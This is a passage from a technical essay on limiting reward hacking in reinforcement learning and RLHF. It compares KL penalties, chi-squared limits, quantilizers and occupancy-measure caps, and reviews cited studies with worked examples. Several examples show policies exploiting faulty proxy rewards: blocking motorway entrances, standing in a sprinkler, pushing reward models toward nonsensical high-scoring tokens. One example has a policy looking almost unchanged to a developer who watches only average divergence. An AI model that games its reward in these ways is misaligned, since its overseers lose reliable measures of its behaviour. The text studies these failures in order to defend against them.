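Shrinking the KL budget doesn't correct a faulty proxy reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that training still maximises that reward, only over a smaller set of policies, and recommends correcting the reward itself. It also cites two large-scale training projects from 2025 that dropped the KL term and still improved their models' reasoning.

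### A budget and a penalty give different guarantees

People often use "KL regularisation" to mean either a KL budget or a KL penalty. A KL budget allows every policy whose divergence is below the limit, including one that uses the whole limit to make a single bad action more likely. A KL penalty subtracts β times the divergence from the reward, and its ideal solution is a single policy, the exponential one. If rewards span a range R, that policy also satisfies the cap of exp(R/β) derived earlier, though the cap may be very large.

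These guarantees can differ greatly in the setting that Moya and colleagues study, where reward is 1 for passing the check and 0 for failing. Suppose the original model passes 60 per cent of the time and β is 0.1. The ideal penalised policy then makes every passing response about 1.7 times (1/0.6) as likely, so the probability of a one-in-a-million hack rises to only about 1.7 in a million.

Training may not reach that ideal policy, but Moya and colleagues prove a limit on the divergence that holds throughout exact gradient training from the original model. The penalised objective starts at the original pass rate and never falls, and the pass rate can't exceed 1, so the divergence is at most (1 − 0.6)/0.1 = 4 nats. They then use Pinsker's inequality to limit the change in the probability of a hack to √(KL/2), but at 4 nats this exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. The two-outcome inequality gives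 a tighter limit, but it still allows the one-in-a-million hack to make up a third of all responses.

Developers can also turn a penalty into a budget without intending to. Many adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, so the cap of exp(R/β) on the density ratio changes with β. Suppose one rare action scores 1, everything else scores 0, and the target is 0.1 nats. If the demonstrators take the action one time in a thousand, β settles at 0.27 and the density ratio is 37. If they take it one time in a billion, β falls to 0.064 and the ratio rises to 6.8 million. In both cases, the ideal policy takes the action as often as the budget allows, which is the worst case if the action is harmful.

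Even with β fixed, the exponential cap can be too loose to help. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. DPO's ideal solution is the exponential policy for the reward that best explains the preferences. Their variant, χPO, changes one line of DPO's objective, replacing the logarithm of the density ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. This adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty, so the ideal policy has the much lower density-ratio cap of a χ² penalty.

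The difference appears in an example where a model gives an ordinary response half the time and each of two special responses with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of preference pairs. The ordinary response has a reward of 0.5, one special response has a reward of 1, and all other responses have a reward of 0. With n = 1,000, about one dataset in seven contains neither special response, so the learned reward may be wrong about which of the two is good.

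Suppose it does, and β is 0.072. The ideal DPO policy then gives the worthless special response half the time, a thousand times as often as the original model did. The ideal χPO policy gives it 0.4 per cent of the time and the ordinary response 99 per cent of the time. The true average reward is 0.49 for χPO and 0.25 for DPO. Raising β protects DPO from the mistake but keeps it from improving much. In a more elaborate version of the example, Huang and colleagues prove that no value of β works well for DPO.

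### A limit averaged over states

Most tasks have many states, and advantage-weighted regression doesn't limit the divergence in each of them. The constraint that Peng and colleagues start from is

$$\sum_s d_\mu(s)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot|s)\big) \;\le\; \delta,$$

where d_μ(s) is how often state s occurs in the demonstrations. A state that makes up a fraction d of the data can therefore have a divergence of up to δ/d, which grows without limit as the state becomes rarer.

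Always taking C in the couriers' state requires a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9. With δ = 0.05, the constraint permits this in any such state that makes up less than 0.7 per cent of the data. In a state the demonstrators never visited, d_μ is zero and the constraint permits any action. A penalty that compares the policy with a trained imitator covers such states, but Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that the imitator can become badly overconfident there.

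The ideal solution can also change sharply in a rare state while its average divergence stays small. Suppose the couriers' choice arises in one state out of a hundred equally common ones, and every action scores the same in the other 99. At β = 0.5, the exponential policy copies the demonstrators exactly in those 99 states and takes C 93 per cent of the time in the remaining one. Its average divergence is 0.06, so the policy would appear almost unchanged to a developer who monitors only the average.

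We might also expect demonstrators to make more mistakes in unusual states, where they have had less practice. Imposing the KL limit separately in each state would remove the averaging problem, but the event bound would still apply within each state.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that a KL limit can fail badly to prevent this when extreme errors in the reward are not rare enough. In the paper, the proxy reward U is the true value V plus an error X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is not.

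Their first theorem says that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original policy, some policy has an average reward as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. To construct it, they choose a high threshold t and scale up the probability of all rewards above t by a common factor, until together these have probability c/t. They scale everything else down to compensate. Each of the boosted outcomes is worth more than t, so the average reward rises by at least about c. For large t, the divergence is at most about

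$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\mu(U>t)}.$$

A heavy tail means that this logarithm eventually grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the whole expression goes to zero.

Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, and c is 10. With t = 1,000, the construction raises the probability of the top outcomes from one in a billion to one in a hundred, which gives a KL divergence of 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, the divergence is only 0.0003, although the density ratio on those outcomes is ten trillion. In both cases the average reward rises by at least 10. If the high rewards are all errors, the true value may not rise. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

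The construction also works with a hidden cost in place of the reward. If the cost is heavy-tailed, the expected cost can be arbitrarily large under any KL budget above zero. A density-ratio cap of ρ still limits the expected cost to ρ times the demonstrators' expected cost, provided that is finite.

The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think a fixed KL target makes that more likely. A policy near its target can gain reward by making its hacks more extreme instead of more frequent, which adds little KL divergence. It may also give up real quality to leave more of the KL limit for hacks.

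The paper's fourth theorem covers a more favourable case. If the error X and the true value V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty increases the average of V without limit. The exponential weight exp(U/β), where U = X + V, splits into exp(X/β) times exp(V/β). Because X and V are independent, the policy favours high V exactly as it would if there were no error. For example, if V is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average rises from 0 to 1/β.

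C breaks the independence assumption, because its high reward and its hidden cost come from the same shortcut. Kwa and colleagues also expect the assumption to fail in practice, and they give an example in which errors occur only on responses of middling quality. The highest scores then all come from middling responses, so selecting for them stops improving quality. (They give the limit of the true value as zero in this example. It is actually the top of the middling range, but the improvement still stops there.)

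*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the same result, drew similar objections. One commenter expected the error and the true value to have similarly heavy tails, and concluded that if the two were not independent, the outcome could be catastrophic, harmless or even good. Someone replied that the outcome then depends mostly on how good the most overrated results are. A random result that the reward overrates by ten trillion points is unlikely to be good.

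In 2024, Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the reward distributions of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This was reassuring about those models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

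In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they also describe a 2026 attack that searches directly over tokens and finds nonsensical outputs with abnormally high rewards. When they trained a model with this attack under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution.

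Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit of any order above 1 prevents unlimited reward inflation when tails fall like exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This includes some heavy tails, those with θ below 1. The largest possible gain in average reward grows with the limit raised to the power 1/θ. The constant in their bound grows to infinity as the order approaches 1, which is the KL case.

Power laws fall outside that class, but the Hölder bound from the previous section covers some of them. With the 1/t³ tail, it gives a finite bound for any order above 1.5, so a χ² limit is enough. A heavier power law needs a higher order, and only the cap works for every tail with a finite average.

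### What a quantilizer gains from a high score

Kwa and colleagues' fifth theorem replaces the KL penalty with a cutoff. The policy samples from the original distribution but keeps only outcomes with a proxy reward above t. When the cutoff keeps exactly the top fraction q, this policy is a q-quantilizer. The theorem assumes that the error is independent of the true value, somewhat more regular than the definition of heavy tails requires, and much heavier-tailed than the true value. Under these assumptions, the average true value falls back to that of the original policy as the cutoff rises, because almost every extremely high score comes from a large error and so gives almost no information about true value.

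A quantilizer with a very small q may therefore gain nothing in true value, even though the designer has accepted a larger multiplier in the cost guarantee. That guarantee still holds, because its proof doesn't depend on where high scores come from.

A simple fault produces the same pattern. Suppose response quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score usually equals quality. One response in a thousand, regardless of quality, triggers a fault that adds 1,000 to its score and causes 1 unit of harm.

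| q | Average true quality | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the demonstrators) | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.74 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.43 | 0.1 |
| 0.002 | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

Quality rises at first, then falls as faulty responses fill more of the top slice. Expected cost is exactly 1/q times the demonstrators' throughout.

A KL penalty does much worse here. Holding the fault to 1 per cent of responses, as the 0.1-quantilizer does, requires a β of about 430, at which average quality rises by only 0.002. The size of the fault determines how strong the penalty must be, but it doesn't affect the quantilizer, as was also the case with the couriers' timing fault.

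Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Clipping the score helps in this example. If the designer caps every score at 4, the exponential policy at β = 1 has an average quality of 0.97 and an expected cost of 0.032. The 0.1-quantilizer still does better on both measures, but by a much smaller margin. But clipping can introduce errors when extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its designers clipped its rewards.

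## Does the bound survive a sequence of decisions?

The quantilizer's bound holds over a long task if the density-ratio cap applies to whole sequences of decisions, or to how often the policy reaches each state-action pair. Capping each decision is not enough, because the small increases allowed at each step multiply. Copying only the best-scoring demonstrations can also break the bound, because some may have scored well by luck, and a policy that copies their actions may not get the same outcomes.

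### Small increases multiply

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, from the first state to the last action. Its probability is the product of the policy's probabilities for each action and the environment's probabilities for each new state. The environment's probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel when we compare the two:

$$\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\mu(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)}.$$

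A cap of 1.1 on the ratio for each action permits a ratio of 1.1^100, or about 13,800, for a trajectory of 100 steps. To keep the trajectory's ratio at 10, the ratio for each step must stay below about 1.023 on average.

Suppose a courier decides 100 times a day whether to keep going or take a break, and has an accident on every day without a break and on no other day. If the demonstrators keep going 90 per cent of the time, they have an accident about once in 37,600 days. A learned policy that keeps going 99 per cent of the time satisfies the cap of 1.1 but has an accident on 37 per cent of days. Neither choice is rare, and a reviewer comparing individual decisions would see only a modest change.

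Compounding requires earlier actions to affect later harms. If the courier instead makes 100 unrelated deliveries, each with its own possible harm, the expected harms add up. A cap of 10 on each action then limits the total expected harm to ten times the demonstrators'.

### Caps on actions, trajectories and the occupancy measure

A cap on the trajectory ratio gives the strongest guarantee. If no trajectory is more than ρ times as likely under the learned policy as under the demonstrators, the quantilizer proof applies with trajectories in place of actions. The policy's expected harm is then at most ρ times the demonstrators', even for harms that depend on the whole history, such as a day without breaks.

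That protection gives up much of the possible reward when the decisions are unrelated. In the earlier three-action example, the demonstrators on average earn 10.5 over 100 deliveries and take C, the dash through the construction site, 0.1 times. Keeping each delivery's ratio below 1.023 raises the average earnings only to 10.7. Sampling from the best tenth of complete trajectories uses the allowance better and earns about 17, but applying a 0.1-quantilizer to each delivery earns 104.

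A cap on the occupancy measure avoids most of this expense. The occupancy measure d_π(s,a) is how often a policy reaches state s and takes action a, usually with later steps counting for less. It includes the effect of earlier actions, because its ratio has two parts:

$$\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_\mu(s,a)} = \frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_\mu(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}.$$

A limit on the action ratio does not limit how often the policy visits each state relative to the demonstrators. If the combined state-action ratio is at most ρ, any cost that adds up over states and actions is at most ρ times the demonstrators' cost. This limit also allows a large action ratio in a state that the policy rarely reaches.

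| Where a cap of 10 applies | Limit on expected cost, relative to the demonstrators | Average reward over 100 unrelated deliveries | Expected number of times C occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | 10 if actions don't affect later states, otherwise up to 10^100 | 104 | 1 |
| Occupancy measure | 10 for costs that add up over states and actions | 104 | 1 |
| Whole trajectory | 10 for any non-negative cost | about 17 | about 0.5 |

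Which harms the occupancy cap prevents depends on what the state records. If the tired courier's state leaves out the time since the last break, the policy that rarely rests has an occupancy ratio of only 1.1, so the cap doesn't prevent the danger. If the state includes that time, 100 choices without a break is a separate state with a ratio of about 13,800. Adding history to the state extends the guarantee to more kinds of harm, but the designer then has many more states to check.

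### Copying the successful trajectories

A natural way to apply a cap to whole trajectories is to keep the best-scoring fraction q of the demonstrations and clone them. Each remaining trajectory is at most 1/q times as common as before, so the filtered data satisfy the cap, but the cloned policy may not.

Suppose the demonstrators begin a task with a risky move 10 per cent of the time and a safe move otherwise. The risky move leads half the time to certain success and half the time to a bad state. In the bad state only a desperate act succeeds, and the demonstrators try it 1 per cent of the time. The safe move succeeds 5 per cent of the time, by luck. A designer keeps only the successes:

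- Risky moves that go well make up 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent of all trajectories.
- Risky moves that a desperate act rescues make up 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.05 per cent.
- Safe moves that succeed make up 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5 per cent.

These add up to 9.55 per cent, so the cap on the filtered data is 1/0.0955, or about 10.5. The clone makes the risky move 5.05/9.55 = 53 per cent of the time. In the bad state it always takes the desperate act, because the filter has removed every record of any other action there.

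But the filter has also removed most visits to the bad state. In the filtered data, a risky move leads to the bad state only 1 per cent of the time, while the clone's risky moves still lead there half the time. The clone therefore takes the desperate path in 26 per cent of attempts, about 529 times as often as the demonstrators, who take it in 0.05 per cent. The path is only 10.5 times as common in the filtered data as in the original data.

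No fixed multiple limits how much more often the clone can take the desperate path than the demonstrators did. If the demonstrators tried the desperate act once in a million visits to the bad state, the cap on the filtered data would still be about 10.5, but the clone would take the desperate path 5.3 million times as often as they did. Making the risky move more predictable doesn't restore a fixed limit either. If the move led to the bad state only once in a thousand times, the desperate path would still become 689 times as likely, though it would occur in only 0.07 per cent of attempts.

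### Why a predictable environment preserves the cap

The general calculation uses two probabilities. Let V(s) be the chance that a trajectory ends up among those the designer keeps, given that the demonstrators have reached state s. Let Q(s,a) be the same chance once they have also taken action a. By Bayes' rule, the clone of the kept trajectories is

$$\pi(a|s) = \mu(a|s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

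The density ratio of a trajectory is the product of these Q/V terms. Pairing each Q with the V of the state that follows gives

$$\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\mu(\tau)} = \frac{1}{V(s_1)} \;\cdot\; \prod_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{Q(s_t,a_t)}{V(s_{t+1})} \;\cdot\; Q(s_T,a_T).$$

In a deterministic environment, an action always leads to the same next state, so Q(s_t,a_t) equals V(s_{t+1}) and every middle term is 1. The last term is a probability, so it is at most 1. If every attempt starts in the same state, V(s_1) is q, so the clone stays within the cap of 1/q.

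In a random environment, a middle term exceeds 1 whenever the next state is worse than the demonstrators could expect. In the example, the chance of success is 0.505 after the risky move but 0.01 in the bad state, so the middle term is 50.5. Multiplying by 1/0.0955 gives the ratio of 529. Density ratios therefore grow most after bad luck, when people are also most likely to try something desperate.

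If attempts start in different states, the ratio can reach 1/V(s_1), which is large when few attempts from s_1 succeed. The designer can prevent this by keeping the same fraction of trajectories from each starting state.

The state must also record everything that determines whether a trajectory is kept, including the reward so far. Suppose demonstrators earn a point on their first move 10 per cent of the time and, independently, take a desperate act later that earns a point 1 per cent of the time. If the designer keeps only trajectories with at least one point, 10.9 per cent remain, so no trajectory should become more than 9.2 times as likely as it was among the demonstrators. A clone whose state omits the score takes the desperate act 9.2 per cent of the time, even when it already has a point. It therefore earns both points 84 times as often as the demonstrators did. Including the score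 in the state keeps the clone within the 9.2 cap.

A language model that answers a single prompt meets these conditions in the ideal case. Its state is the text so far, and adding a given token always produces the same new text. The earlier limit for cloning responses that pass a test, one divided by the pass rate, therefore holds even though the model chooses one token at a time. Replies from users or unpredictable results from software tools make the next state partly random, and the calculation no longer gives this limit.

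### Luck in return-conditioned imitation

The same problem arises in return-conditioned imitation, which trains a policy on all the demonstrations, with the return that followed as an extra input, and then sets that input to a high return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) showed in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that the ideal policy multiplies each action's demonstrated probability by P(return|s,a)/P(return|s). This ratio is the Q/V term above, with "achieves the requested return" in place of "is kept".

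They were concerned about lost reward. In one of their examples, the demonstrators split their choices equally between an action that always earns 1 − ε and a gamble that earns 1 with probability ε and otherwise nothing. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 always gambles, because only the gamble has produced that return. With ε = 0.01, it earns 0.01 on average instead of a certain 0.99.

Asking for a more modest return would fix that case, but not another of their examples. The demonstrators take a good action 1 per cent of the time, and it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Their usual action succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Asking for success makes the policy choose each action half the time, so it succeeds only half the time. The only possible returns are 0 and 1, so no better request exists. The cost guarantee still holds, because the good action becomes 50 times as likely and the cap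 is 50.5. In a single decision Q/V can never exceed 1/q, so luck reduces reward there, but breaking the bound takes at least two decisions.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the average return falls short of the requested one by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2,$$

where H is the number of steps, α is the share of demonstrations with the requested return, and ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual outcome. Rewards are between 0 and 1 per step. With 100 steps, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives 120, which is more than the highest possible return of 100. Even slight randomness can therefore remove the guarantee in a long task. It is also a limit on lost reward, so it would not reveal a rare desperate act that succeeds.

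*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) examines the failure of two popular return-conditioned methods, decision transformers and RvS, in random environments. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find a further difficulty even without randomness, because very high returns can be exponentially rare. In their deterministic example, the better first move becomes more likely only if the designer asks for a return above H/2. In a task of 20 steps, the demonstrators reach such a return at most once in 20 billion attempts. They present this as a problem of collecting enough data, but it is equally a problem for a cap on trajectory ratios, because the cap would have to be at least 20 billion to allow any benefit at that first step.

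### Choosing among plans

Filtering breaks the bound in a random environment because no real policy could have produced the filtered data. A designer can avoid this by selecting plans before the environment's random outcomes are known. A plan specifies an action for every state that might arise, and we can treat the demonstrators as drawing one at random at the start of each attempt. The designer ranks the plans by expected success and samples from the best fraction q.

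No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely. The probability of a trajectory is an average over plans, so no trajectory becomes more than 1/q times as likely either, however random the environment is.

In the example, the demonstrators follow "risky, then desperate if necessary" 0.1 per cent of the time, and this plan succeeds with probability 1. They follow "risky, then give up" 9.9 per cent of the time, with success probability 0.5, and "safe" 90 per cent of the time, with success probability 0.05. The next table uses q = 0.0955, the fraction of all trajectories that succeed.

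| | Probability of the risky move | Probability of the desperate path | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 0.096 |
| Filtered data | 0.53 | 0.0052 | 1 |
| Clone of the filtered data | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Quantilizer over plans | 1 | 0.0052 | 0.51 |

The quantilizer over plans succeeds almost as often as the clone but takes the desperate path about a fiftieth as often. However, the designer must rank the plans by how often each would succeed, which requires a model of the environment or many attempts with each plan, while filtering needs only the recorded outcomes.

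The number of plans also grows exponentially with the number of states. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, avoids listing them by working with the occupancy measure. The method finds the policy that maximises

$$\sum_s d(s)\,r(s) \;-\; \eta\,\max_s \frac{d(s)}{d_\mu(s)},$$

where d(s) is the sum of d(s,a) over actions and η is a price on the largest occupancy ratio. The policy may never enter a state that the demonstrators never reach. The occupancy measure must also be achievable in the environment, which requires

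$$\sum_a d(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_1(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,d(s,a)$$

for every state s′. Here p_1 is the distribution of starting states, P gives the chance of each next state, and γ is the discount factor. This equation makes the visits to a state match the starts there plus the arrivals from other states, so the solution can't assume good luck in the way that filtered data do.

All these conditions are linear once the program has one inequality for each state's ratio. Kosoy proves that a computer can therefore find an exact solution in polynomial time. In each state s, the policy then takes action a with probability proportional to d(s,a). Harm in the formula depends only on the state, so a designer worried about a particular action would record the last action in the state. If we replace the penalty η with a cap of 10.5, the solution in the risky-move example is the same as the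 quantilizer over plans.

The calculation requires a complete list of states, the environment's transition probabilities and the demonstrators' occupancy measure. These might be available for a warehouse robot with a few thousand possible states, but they would not be for an agent that browses the web.

### Quantilizing without demonstrators

Everitt and colleagues also studied tasks with many steps. Their quantilizer picks at random among high-reward states instead of relying on demonstrators. If the agent can stay in any state and high true rewards are common, its average reward can be within 1 − (1 − √(m/N))² of the best possible, where m of the N states are corrupt. With one corrupt state in a thousand, the loss is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

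In most tasks, an agent can't collect reward by standing still. Everitt and colleagues explain why extending the method to choose at random among high-reward policies fails. There may be many ways to reach and leave a single corrupt state, so many policies that look different could all get their reward from the same fault. A quantilizer over plans can address this when demonstrators are available. If many of the demonstrators' plans pass through a harmful state, their expected cost already includes that harm, and the quantilizer's expected cost is at most a multiple of theirs.

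Without demonstrators, Everitt and colleagues group rewarding states into sets that don't overlap and find a policy that collects reward from each set. The agent picks one of the states at random and follows the policy for its set. A policy that draws on many states is therefore more likely to be chosen, and it gets most of its reward from uncorrupted states unless many of its states are corrupt. The guarantee weakens when the agent spends much of its time travelling. If no policy earns more than 0.1 per step on average, their bound allows a loss of at least 0.9. They describe the general method as unsuitable for practical use because it begins by estimating the value of every fixed policy.

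The test of the simpler version used a small grid with one corrupt tile, which displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four tiles that displayed their true reward of 0.9. With four of these accurate tiles, ordinary Q-learning earned a true reward of 0.009 on average and a softmax version earned 0.11. The quantilizing agent earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on its reward threshold. With one accurate tile, it earned 0.38 at the lowest threshold but only 0.05 at the highest. Results varied widely between runs because an agent that picks one tile and stays there can still pick the corrupt one.

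### When the proxy is correlated with the true reward

A limit on the average occupancy ratio can also give a guarantee over many steps if the designer knows how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the states and actions that a base policy visits. Here, the demonstrator policy μ is the base policy.

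Let J be a policy's average reward over its occupancy measure, R the true reward and R̃ the proxy. The standard deviations σ describe how much each reward varies under the demonstrators. Their main theorem gives

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\mu,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\mu,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(d_\pi\|d_\mu)}\right).$$

The theorem applies only if the learned policy stays inside the support of the demonstrators' occupancy measure, because a correlation measured on their behaviour gives no information about states and actions they never reach. Inside the support, the proof uses the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as the χ² bound for a single decision. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain has variance 1 − r², and the χ² divergence limits how far a new policy can exploit it.

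We can test the theorem on the three-action courier example, in which C earns a proxy reward of 5. If each C also does harm worth 10 units of reward, its true reward is −5 and the correlation is 0.57. For the 0.1-quantilizer, the theorem guarantees that true reward rises by at least 0.55 standard deviations, and it actually rises by 2.48. For the exponential policy at β = 1, the theorem allows true reward to fall by up to 1.70 standard deviations, and it actually falls by 1.33.

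If C does harm worth more than about 23 units, the correlation r becomes negative and the theorem no longer applies. The quantilizer's cost bound still holds, so it covers harms too large for the theorem. The correlation is also hard to estimate when harm is rare. In a sample of records without C, the proxy and the true reward agree perfectly, so the estimate of r is 1 and the penalty calculated from the theorem would be zero.

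Even with the right correlation, the lower bound may never rise above zero. Laidlaw and colleagues construct such a case for every r between 0 and 1, even though the support contains a policy with higher proxy and true rewards. A designer can still use the bound to avoid a policy that might be worse than the demonstrators.

### Why limits on actions cannot guarantee improvement

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no f-divergence between action probabilities, such as the KL or χ² divergence, can give a comparable guarantee. For any such penalty, scaled by any strictly increasing function, they construct an environment where a policy scores higher than the base policy on the penalised objective but has a lower true reward.

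In their construction, the agent can move from a good state to a bad one but cannot return, and the proxy wrongly scores the bad one higher. The learned policy doubles the base policy's small probability of moving at each step. If that probability rises from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, the KL divergence at that step is only about 0.004. But the change applies at every step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the learned policy spends a third less discounted time in the good state.

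This theorem shows that improvement on the base policy can't be guaranteed, which is a different guarantee from keeping cost within a fixed multiple of the base policy's. In this case, time in the bad state grows by a factor of only 4/3, less than the action ratio of two. The example of the courier's breaks, by contrast, shows that action caps can fail to keep cost within a useful multiple.

Small changes to individual decisions can add up, as a simulation of insulin treatment shows. The proxy reward includes the cost of insulin, so a policy learns to give slightly less of it each time. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. These unusual glucose levels would count against a limit on the occupancy measure.

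### What happened in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared limits on actions with limits on occupancy measures in five environments, each with a known true reward and a faulty proxy. In traffic control, the proxy rewards average speed, so an unconstrained policy blocks motorway entrances to keep the main road moving. In the pandemic task, the proxy omits the political cost of restrictions. The third environment was the insulin task, and the fourth was a grid where a robot can stand in a sprinkler so that all its tomatoes appear watered. In the fifth, a language model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

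They trained each combination five times at several penalty strengths. The table gives the median true reward at the best strength, and higher is better in every column.

| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | RLHF | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
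| χ², actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, state occupancy | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | n/a | 7.07 |
| χ², state occupancy | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | n/a | 9.07 |
| KL, state–action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a | 6.86 |
| χ², state–action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | n/a | 8.54 |

The insulin results are the clearest evidence for limiting occupancy. Limits on actions left the policy slightly worse than the base policy, while the best occupancy limit achieved most of the possible gain. The χ² limit on states and actions together gave the best result in three of the four environments where the two approaches differ.

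The exceptions are large. In traffic, the χ² limit on state occupancy barely improved on the base policy and did much worse than either limit on actions. The KL limit on state occupancy gave unstable results there, with a median of −1.34 and a standard deviation of 22.6. In the pandemic task, the KL limit on state occupancy did better than the χ² limit on state occupancy and every other limit, but its result was still far below the −2.65 of a policy trained on the true reward.

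The RLHF column has no separate occupancy results because each task is a single decision, in which the model receives a prompt and gives one response. This makes the two kinds of limit identical. For KL, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the limits remain identical if each token is treated as a separate action, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They expect the limits to differ for language-model agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

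These experiments measure average true reward under a penalty, so they don't test whether a rare harm stays within a fixed multiple of its original frequency. They also show the methods at their best, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the penalty strength, which a designer with only a proxy could not do.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, address that difficulty by considering every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst one. After standardising both rewards, and writing p for the policy's average proxy reward, they prove that its true reward improves by at least

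$$r\,p \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(d_\pi\|d_\mu)-p^2}.$$

The added −p² accounts for the part of the policy's departure from the demonstrators that is needed to achieve its higher proxy reward. In the courier example with harm worth 10, this raises the quantilizer's guaranteed improvement from 0.55 to 0.65 standard deviations. For the exponential policy, it gives a fall of 1.33, which exactly matches the actual fall.

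The theorem still requires the support condition, because the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be where the demonstrators never go. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still entered such regions in some environments. That method estimates the occupancy ratio with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. The discriminator had received too few training updates to estimate the ratio accurately. Training it for longer greatly reduced the time policies spent outside the support.

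In their experiments on the same five environments, the new method had the best worst-case reward and remained competitive on the true reward. They searched for the r with the best worst-case return, which doesn't require the true reward, and chose values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. But the worst-case scores exclude trajectories in which a policy reached states and actions outside the demonstrators' support, where the theorem gives no protection. They reported separately how often this happened.

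The discriminator flagged no unseen states or actions in the pandemic and insulin tasks, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have failed to recognise them. Their bound on its average error shrinks at best with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes at least 16 times as much data.

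## Does a trained network obey the constraint it was derived from?

A trained network usually obeys the constraint only approximately, and its errors can be largest for the actions that matter most. The ideal reweighted policy never takes an action that the demonstrators never took, but a network trained to copy it can take such actions often. The demonstrator policy μ is also usually an estimate, so even a policy that satisfies a constraint exactly may satisfy it relative to the wrong distribution.

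### What the training loss misses

The training loss is the average of −log π_θ(a) under the ideal policy π*, so it is high when the network π_θ gives little probability to an action in the data. Probability on actions outside the data raises the loss only by leaving less for actions in the data. Suppose a network matches π* except that it moves a share δ of its probability to actions outside the data. Its loss rises by −log(1−δ), which is only about 0.01 when δ is 1 per cent. But over 100 decisions, that network has a 63 per cent chance of taking at least one action outside the data.

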